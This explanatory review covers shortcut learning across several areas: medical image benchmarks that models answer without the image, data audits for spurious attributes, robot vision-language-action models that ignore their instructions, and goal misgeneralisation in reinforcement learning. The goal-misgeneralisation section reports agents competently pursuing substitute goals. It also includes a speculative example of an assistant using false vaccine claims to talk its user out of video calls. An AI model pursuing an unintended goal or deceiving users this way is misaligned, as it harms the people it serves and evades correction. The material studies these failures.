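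The other test gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced one to four of the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions and kept the right answer.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Replacing the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones made the question easier with the image, as expected, but without the image accuracy fell to chance, even though the right answer was still listed. If GPT-5 had memorised only which answer belongs to which question, this change should have done little harm, so the model evidently used the options as a set. This may have worked because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which makes the right one the most typical option. GPT-5 may instead have memorised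 the complete question with its original options, so the test weakens the memorisation explanation without excluding it.

### Swapping the image

Removing the image from a question leaves it without a well-founded answer, but swapping the image can make a different answer right. A swap therefore tests for an invariance failure, as pasting a water bird over a land bird does. Gu and colleagues chose 40 *NEJM* questions whose answers depend on specific visual features. They replaced each image with one that fits a wrong option and left the text unchanged.

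| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings between images and answers instead of interpreting the images. The results support only part of this. A model that ignored the image would give the same answers before and after the swap. If GPT-5 had done this, at least 83.3% of its answers would have been wrong after the swap, so it would have scored at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so in at least 35% of the cases it must have switched to the new right answer because the image changed.

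In the other half, GPT-5 got the new image wrong, perhaps because it stuck to an answer it had memorised or that seemed plausible from the text. The new images may also be harder, since they vary in how clearly they show the disease, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The wrong answers could help to separate these explanations. If GPT-5 relied on memory, it should keep giving the answer that was correct for the original image, whereas errors caused by unclear images should be spread over all the options. Doctors could also attempt both versions, to measure the difference in difficulty directly.

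A small drop in accuracy is not enough to call a model robust. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by five points, for example, but it started at 36.7%, and with only 40 questions the gain amounts to about two more correct answers.

Newer models did better than older ones even in the harder versions of these tests, which Gu and colleagues count as real but modest progress. Their results describe models from 2025 and may not apply to the models that have replaced them. The questions remain flawed for any new model, because it could still score higher by guessing better.

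### Questions that give away their answers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined the questions more closely. They audited 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks, including those of *JAMA* and *NEJM*, and tested a group of models under several conditions. Across 13 configurations of open models, meaning models that anyone can download, average accuracy was:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
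|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Removing the image lowered these models' scores by less than nine points on average. The answer options also contain information. On the MedThinkVQA benchmark, a diagnostic program given only the options and some details derived from them, including their source dataset, picked the right answer 57.78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

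Such a result shows that a cue exists but not that models use it, so Wang and colleagues edited the questions to remove one cue at a time. For example, the right answer is sometimes the longest and most detailed option, because its author took care to make it strictly correct. GPT-5.4, a language model, proposed small edits that made the lengths more similar without changing the right answer. Removing this cue from 306 questions lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points. Removing wording such as "always" and "never", which makes wrong options look implausible, lowered accuracy by 3.50 points on a set of 101 questions. On another set of 101, removing details of location or direction that only the right answer had lowered it by 4.77 points.

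In the length experiment, models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited ones 2.87 points less often, as they would if they relied on length. If the edits had only made the questions harder for some unrelated reason, errors should have increased for all the wrong options. The edits may also have made the edited options more plausible in content, so this evidence is strong but not conclusive. Reviewers judged 142 of a sample of 150 edited questions to be medically valid.

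Wang and colleagues also assembled a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, by repairing some questions and leaving out others. Accuracy on it was 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with the options alone. Both figures are below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the selection probably favoured questions that the tested models got wrong without the image, and another model could do better. They describe the set as shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free. They also stress that no type of cue is always spurious. An arrow may point out the answer in one image and show which spot the question is about in another, and a patient's age may be essential to the diagnosis.

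Tests that edit the text have their own limitation. In *Medical-Checklist*, Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) gave models an image with two captions, one correct and the other with a single medical term replaced at random by another of the same type. None of the four specialised medical models they tested was as accurate as they had expected. Most of the altered captions are medical nonsense, though, so a model with good medical knowledge could reject many of them without looking at the image. Passing the test would therefore not show that a model uses the image, although failing it is a bad sign.

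### Auditing the data before a model exists

All these tests need a trained model, and most began with someone who suspected a particular cue. Drenkow and colleagues developed G-AUDIT, a method that examines the training data instead. For each attribute recorded about the examples, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the image's original size, it tests whether the attribute helps to predict the label and whether a network can detect it in the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are true.

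The first quantity is called utility. It is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Applied to the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, the basic formula gives 0.478 bits for the uncertainty about pneumonia and 0.323 bits once the hospital is known. The hospital's utility is the difference, 0.155 bits, so knowing it removes about a third of the uncertainty. (Drenkow and colleagues also correct the value for chance agreement, which depends on the number of categories.)

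The second quantity, detectability, is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The whole audit works as follows:

1. Compute each attribute's utility from the labels and records. This needs no training.
2. Divide the dataset into several equal parts and set one aside.
3. Train a network on the other parts to predict the attribute from the input, for example the hospital from the X-ray.
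4. Use it to predict the attribute for the part set aside, and repeat until every example has a prediction.
5. Compute the mutual information between predicted and actual values, which gives the detectability.
6. Plot both quantities for every attribute, and let experts decide whether those that score high on both are legitimate evidence or flaws in the data.

In the X-ray data, the hospital would score high on both, since a network could identify it almost without error. An audit could therefore have flagged it before anyone trained a pneumonia detector.

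Step 3 needs care because an attribute can be detectable only through the disease. If malignant skin lesions are more common in older patients, a network could predict a patient's age from malignancy even if nothing else in the image is related to age. When the disease causes the image's appearance, Drenkow and colleagues prevent this by training separate networks on the malignant and benign examples, so malignancy can't help predict age.

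In other tasks the input determines the label, as when people read a doctor's note and label its wording. Separating these examples by label would create false associations. Drenkow and colleagues illustrate this with two causes of death, trauma and disease. The two are independent in patients as a whole, but among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease. For such tasks the researchers train a single network on all the examples.

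They applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
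| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes have nothing to do with the patient and are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. A check limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. The networks could detect an image's original height even after the researchers had resized all images to the same dimensions, so resizing had left other traces of the source. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but gave no information about the label in this dataset.

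A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the method includes an optional calibration. The researchers add an artificial mark to each image, such as a watermark in a fixed place, which at first matches the label perfectly. They weaken the relation by giving a share of the images the wrong mark, and train a classifier at each strength. They then test each classifier with the mark related to the label as in training, and again with the mark always contradicting it. The difference in performance indicates how much harm a shortcut of that utility could do. For the riskiest attributes in ISIC 2019, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper bound, because it assumes that the network can detect the shortcut perfectly and that the relation reverses completely in use, whereas in a new clinic the relation would more often weaken than reverse.

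The method also works on text and tables. For recognising stigmatising language in doctors' notes, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relies on the specialty can still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients in the dataset were women and about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black. In intensive care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a temperature nobody had entered. Whether staff take a measurement can reflect how ill they think the patient is, or just the hospital's habits.

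*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, used results from hundreds of trained models to check that the method identifies nearly imperceptible artefacts that bias models. Neither version shows that a given model will use a flagged attribute. Both also depend on which attributes were recorded. If nobody had recorded which department took each X-ray, an audit of Mount Sinai's data could not have ranked the department as a risk, and the inverted colours might have gone unnoticed until someone looked through the images.

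## Robots that tolerate reworded instructions because they ignore them

A medical model can answer some questions about an image from the text alone. Robots can have the reverse problem, where the camera image makes the written instruction unnecessary.

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Many start as a general model of images and text. Developers then train them on recorded demonstrations, each containing an instruction, the images and the movements that carried it out. The trained model uses the instruction and current images to output a short series of arm and gripper movements, then repeats this with new images until the task is done or time runs out.

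LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, is the most common benchmark for these models. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial (the same bowl in different places), Object (different groceries to put in a basket), Goal (different tasks in one scene) and Long (mostly tasks with several steps). A program checks whether the scene has reached the goal state, and the score is the share of attempts that reach it in time. Leading models score above 90%, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task, and differs only by small changes in the starting positions.

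### From reworded to blank instructions

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, an open model from 2025, gave these results:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% |
| Lighting | 85.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% |
| Image noise | 76.7% |
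| Camera position | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2% |

Rewording the instructions did little harm compared with moving the robot, although some of the new wordings were strange. In one, "push the plate to the front of the stove" became an order to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking area.

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might understand varied language, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. They thought keyword matching unlikely because some rewordings, like the one about the plate, replaced the keywords. To decide between the other two, they left the instruction blank. A model that relies on understanding its instructions should then fail, but on the Object suite OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before.

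Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test in *When Vision Overrides Language* and published figures for every suite. The table shows these figures beside the rewording results from Fei and colleagues, which come from a later version of their benchmark that leaves out the easiest variants.

| Suite | Original instruction | Blank instruction | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
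| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 53.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

On three suites, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with a reworded one. Goal is different because all ten of its tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The 10.0% is what a robot would score if it always carried out the same one of the ten. There the model does need its instruction, and rewording cost it about 45 points. The modest average loss therefore came from suites where the instruction hardly mattered, and it isn't evidence of a good grasp of language. (Fei and colleagues reported a marked drop with blank instructions only on Long, which conflicts with these figures. Their own rewording results, with by far the lowest score on Goal, fit the figures of Fang and colleagues better.)

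### Naming a different object

Removing an input and changing it test different things, as with the medical images. Fei and colleagues therefore also changed the instruction on the Object suite to name another object in the same scene, and adjusted the goal to match. For example, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". The success rate fell almost to zero.

In nearly all the recorded attempts that Fei and colleagues examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, when told to put the butter in the basket, it put the soup there. This suggests that the robot's score of zero wasn't due to an inability to grasp the new object.

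Fang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes, some with unfamiliar objects added. They recorded whether the robot completed the task it was given or the one paired with that scene in training.

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
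| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

They also removed the object that the old task required and kept the new instructions. Average success on one group of tasks rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the old object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do. The remaining failures may be partly due to a lack of skill.

The robot seems to use the layout of the scene as its shortcut, more than the sight of a particular object. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made almost the same movements. When they removed the salad dressing it was supposed to pick up, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. A memorised movement would also explain why performance drops so much when the starting position changes.

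### What a rewording test rewards

The layout is a spurious feature, and rewording the instruction does not change it. A robot that never used its instruction, like the imaginary classifier that ignored its input, would therefore score just as well in any rewording test. A robot that read every word might sometimes misunderstand an odd phrase and score lower.

This matters for safety because people normally redirect such a robot by giving it a new instruction. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to carry the pan from the stove to the table, and someone tells it to bring the cloth instead because the pan is still hot. A robot that relies on the layout will still carry the pan, as smoothly as before, so the person will see no fault in its movements to suggest that the instruction had no effect.

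### Scenes that already determine the task

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, trace the problem to the one-task-per-scene design of most LIBERO suites. If each layout always comes with the same task, a model can learn the right movements from the images alone. This can be stated as an inequality. Let $V$ be the image, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the right action. Then

$$I(A; L \mid V) \le H(L \mid V),$$

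where the left side is the information the instruction adds about the action once the image is known, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. With one instruction per scene, the right side is zero, so training gives the model no reason to use the words. With ten equally likely instructions in one scene, as in the Goal suite, it is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

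*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) estimates the right side by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a single video frame. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction was much higher in a pick-and-place dataset built for the study than in the benchmark data used for comparison.

Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 attempted each new task 20 times. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks but only 21.4% at the new ones.

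| What changed in the instruction | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of several identical objects to move | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 never put an object in a new place, in 260 attempts. Some of these attempts were in the Goal scene, where it normally tells ten instructions apart. It may therefore use an instruction there as a label for one of ten learned tasks, without treating "on the stove" as a part it can combine with other objects.

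A second proposed cause is the lack of variety in the language of the training data. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in each robot dataset they audited were unique. LIBERO has 112 different instructions made from 79 words. RT-1, a large collection of kitchen demonstrations, has 577 made from 49 words, and its robot often picks up bananas but never moves them. In datasets that put more emphasis on language, 39% to 80% of the instructions were unique. Fewer than 1% of all the instructions contained a negation, so models have had little chance to learn what "don't" means.

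Wanna and colleagues describe the data and don't claim that repetition causes the failures. Much of the repetition arises because people record many demonstrations of the same command. The inequality also suggests that varied wording wouldn't be enough. If getting the soup is still the only task in that scene, the model can keep ignoring the instruction however it is worded.

### Models that do react to language

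Fei and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that almost all models ignore their instructions. In their own results, rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of the original OpenVLA from 76.5% to 26.8% and that of π0 from 94.2% to 61.0%. In the part of LIBERO-CF that tests spatial instructions, π0 completed the new task more often than the old one (34.4% versus 19.1%).

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence. It tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The altered instructions always kept the same goal. The table gives success at the middle strength for six of the models. "Details removed" means that words such as "black" or "next to the plate" were often missing.

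| Model | Undisturbed | Reworded | Details removed | Two distracting clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 64.0% | 52.5% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 70.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 62.0% | 42.0% | 64.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 51.0% | 37.5% | 52.0% |

π0.5's score fell from 97.0% to 74.5% with very light image compression alone, so something common to all the disturbed runs may have lowered their scores. It is safer to compare the last three columns with each other than with the first.

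Adding even one distracting clause reduced success to 0.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5% for AVA-VLA, although the original instruction was still there in full. Both models react to the instruction, but that doesn't mean they follow it. The right action hadn't changed, so the collapse is a sensitivity failure. OpenVLA-OFT therefore has both faults, since it continues the old task when the instruction names a new object and fails when a distracting clause is added.

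The form of the extra text evidently matters. Some of the rewordings by Fei and colleagues also contained irrelevant context, such as "before turning on the burner". OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites as in LIBERO-MOR, still succeeded with 83.6% of their rewordings. Chen and colleagues suggest examining how the models format instructions, where their attention goes and what their training covered.

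The "details removed" column is better evidence that some models use what the words mean. GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA did 20 and 25 points worse with missing details than with reworded instructions, while OpenVLA-OFT did only two points worse. But Chen and colleagues never changed the goal, so their results don't show whether any of these models would switch to a different task.

### Newer models and training methods

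Fei and colleagues raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. With reworded instructions it improved from 81.0% to 85.8%, but on the Goal suite it reached only 55.1%. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 81.14% on a sample of the benchmark with a model that also learns to predict features of future images. Both overall scores average all seven kinds of change, none of which requires a different task, so a robot that can't be redirected could also achieve them.

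Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, address a related shortcut, in which models rely on irrelevant parts of the image. During training, they reward the model for attending to the robot and the relevant objects. With stray objects on the table, π0.5's success rate at stacking three blocks in simulation rose from 61% to 88%. They also found improvements on a physical robot but didn't test changed instructions.

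Hou and Zhao tried the direct remedy, which is to train on several tasks in the same scene.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% shows that the robot could learn the movements, but a model trained on a single task doesn't need language to pick the task. With more tasks, the gains mostly disappeared. Hou and Zhao interpret this as a fundamental limitation of current models. The evidence for that is weak, because all the runs with several tasks had the same number of training steps, so each task got less training as the number of tasks grew.

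Fang and colleagues instead change how a trained model chooses its movements. They compute one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose the usual object is on the left and the one named in the instruction is on the right. Without the instruction, the arm would move 10 cm to the left. With it, the arm would move only 2 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 8 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value they use for π0.5, the shift becomes 12 cm and the arm moves 2 cm to the right. If the instruction makes no difference, the bracket is zero and changing ω has no effect.

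The better version of this method uses a separate model, trained without instructions, to compute $a_{\text{uncond}}$. It raised π0.5's success on the new tasks in LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT, whose movements depended less on the instruction, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

### Tests on a physical robot

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm. In most scenes, they trained the model on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others, to imitate the imbalance in ordinary robot data. One scene had three identical white cups, and most demonstrations used the middle one. When told to take the left cup, the robot touched it in only 20% of attempts; for the right cup, the figure was 30%. Their correction method raised the success rate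 across the physical tests by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

The researchers created the imbalance themselves, so these tests show that the failure can occur on real hardware but don't measure how common it is in robots already in use. The tests also suggest that a few more demonstrations can help. When the task was to put a cup in a basket, the uncorrected model succeeded in none of ten attempts without a demonstration of that task, in two after one demonstration and in eight after two. When the task was to take the right-hand cup, it succeeded in zero, three and two attempts respectively, so a second demonstration didn't help on every task.

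## CoinRun: an agent that stays skilled and pursues the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in simple video games, where they could control its cause.

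### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time, and only the coin gives a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. In these levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The trained agent also completed new levels with the coin in the same place. When they placed the coin randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

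The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident on the way, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their baseline was a program that moves right and jumps at random.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
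| Trained agent | 59.13% |

The trained agent's advantage of 3.6 percentage points may come only from dying or getting stuck less often. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent, trained with a different algorithm, earned almost the same reward as before, so it had hardly relied on seeing the coin.

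Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted failures of skill (dying or getting stuck) separately from failures of goal (reaching the end without the coin). Failures of goal became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post about the experiment, put the reduction at about two thirds and noted that failures of skill became more frequent.

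### What the agent had learned instead

In training, moving right and going to the end wall both led to the coin. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned a different substitute from the actor's. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them across 950 images. A developer who inspected only the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

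Inspection on ordinary levels could mislead too. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent seemed to show that its critic valued the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. (Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the two sets of levels came from slightly different versions of the game, which may explain part of the change.)

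### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

Let $R$ be the actual reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a hypothetical reward for reaching the right end of the level. On the original training levels, the agent earns one exactly when it earns the other. PPO learns only from the rewards it receives, so training on $R'$ would have produced the same updates as training on $R$. The actual reward contained no mistake. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a different problem, in which the reward is a poor stand-in for what the designers want.

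The choice between $R$ and $R'$ therefore depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the real goal. "Move right" is a very simple rule, and it works on every training level.

A few levels that do separate the goals may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where the return is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a share α of the training levels separates the goals. A policy that does everything right on the other levels and follows the wrong goal on these loses at most 1 on each of them, so

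$$V^R(\pi^*) - V^R(\pi_{\text{wrong}}) \le \alpha,$$

where $V^R$ is the average return in training and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. With α = 1%, the wrong policy is within 0.01 of the best one, and training that stops once it is that close may stop there. If every level in actual use separates the goals and the wrong policy loses more than 0.5 on each, the average loss rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5.

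### A broader definition

Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. A model is capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. The definition doesn't refer to reinforcement learning or require the model to represent a goal internally.

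In one example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it got fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

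Another example involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. In these dialogues, the model outputs questions about the variables' values and then computes the expression. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher still output a question about the value of 6. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to output at least one question first.

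### Why competence can make the failure worse

CoinRun shows that an agent can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that this is worse than losing the skill. The lowest possible reward is zero, and an agent that runs to the end hits some coins by accident.

Shah and colleagues describe a three-dimensional game that provides better evidence. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could see its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moves at random. When they turned the agent's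 view upside down instead, it got stuck, which brings little or no penalty in this game.

So the harm depends on what the agent's skills let it do. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. Accidents can also be very serious, for example if the system is flying an aircraft. A wrong goal can also make an improvement dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one to predict the results of its actions and one to score them. If the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong results more reliably, even though an ordinary robustness test would count those predictions as progress.

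Shah and colleagues extend the argument to future systems by imagining an assistant that learned, before the Covid-19 pandemic, to arrange someone's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking tables and uses false claims about vaccines to talk its user out of video calls. This is speculation, but the mechanism is the same as in CoinRun, because a condition that never varied in training has changed.

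### Does "goal" add anything to "spurious feature"?

One could describe CoinRun without the word "goal" by saying that the right-hand end of the level is a spurious feature, which the agent relies on as a classifier relies on a lake. Shah and colleagues give some support to the objection that "goal" is unnecessary, since they say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralisation. On their reading, the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had the goal of detecting the hospital, which adds nothing to the earlier description of the network.

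For an agent, the word makes a further prediction. A classifier gives one answer, while an agent makes hundreds of choices in a row. To say that it has a goal is to predict that these choices will lead to the same outcome from different starting points and around new obstacles. Langosco and colleagues turn this into a test that compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

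The first averages over possible goals $R$, and the second over fixed rules $d$ that map what the agent observes to its next move. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher than the second, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. On a small grid, the test gave a path to the wrong place a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and gave a path that broke down about 7%. But the researchers scripted these paths, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

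CoinRun supports the "goal" description only weakly, because "move right and avoid obstacles" is close to a fixed rule. In a second experiment that supports it better, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where cheese was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Every maze had a different layout, so the agent could not have reached the corner each time by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

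Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the prediction on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, some of them for one object first and then for another. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs that 24 objects allow, and recorded which one it reached first. If an agent has consistent preferences, one score per object should be enough to predict its choices:

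$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because it rewarded each agent for only one object at a time.

Shape usually affected the scores more than colour did, and features that an agent had learned to pursue in the first stage kept some of their value after the second stage. A network that only adds up a value for each feature would also produce consistent preferences, so the result doesn't show that the agents represent a goal in any richer sense.

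Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite order in a maze where the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined this choice with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. The agents had learned to detect the object through one arbitrary colour channel of the image, and retraining with a different random seed could change their preference. To explain the source of a wrong goal, researchers therefore still have to look for the feature the agent learned. Describing a skilled agent as having a goal is useful for predicting what it will do once it has learned that feature.

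### Training on levels that separate the goals

The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not enough in every game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed such levels to make up about 1% of training levels in one game and about 10% in the other two. Limited variety can still be enough. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

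Random sampling wastes most of its effort on levels that cannot separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead select levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level θ and the return of the current policy π:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores moved cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese has moved, however rare they are. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

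1. Generate new levels from the ordinary mixture and let the current agent play them.
2. Estimate the regret on each level, and store the levels where it is highest.
3. Train the agent on stored levels and update their regret estimates.
4. Alternate between looking for new levels and training on stored ones.

The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and tests the edited versions. In theory, if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also achieves a return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

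In the game with cheese in a corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals, while random sampling failed. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. Exact values require a program that solves each level, which real tasks rarely allow. The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible return on a level from the best return the agent has ever achieved there. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, using this estimate made ACCEL do worse than random sampling. Chests were scarce on the levels that mattered, so the agent rarely did well there by chance, and the estimate was too low to show how much better it could have done.

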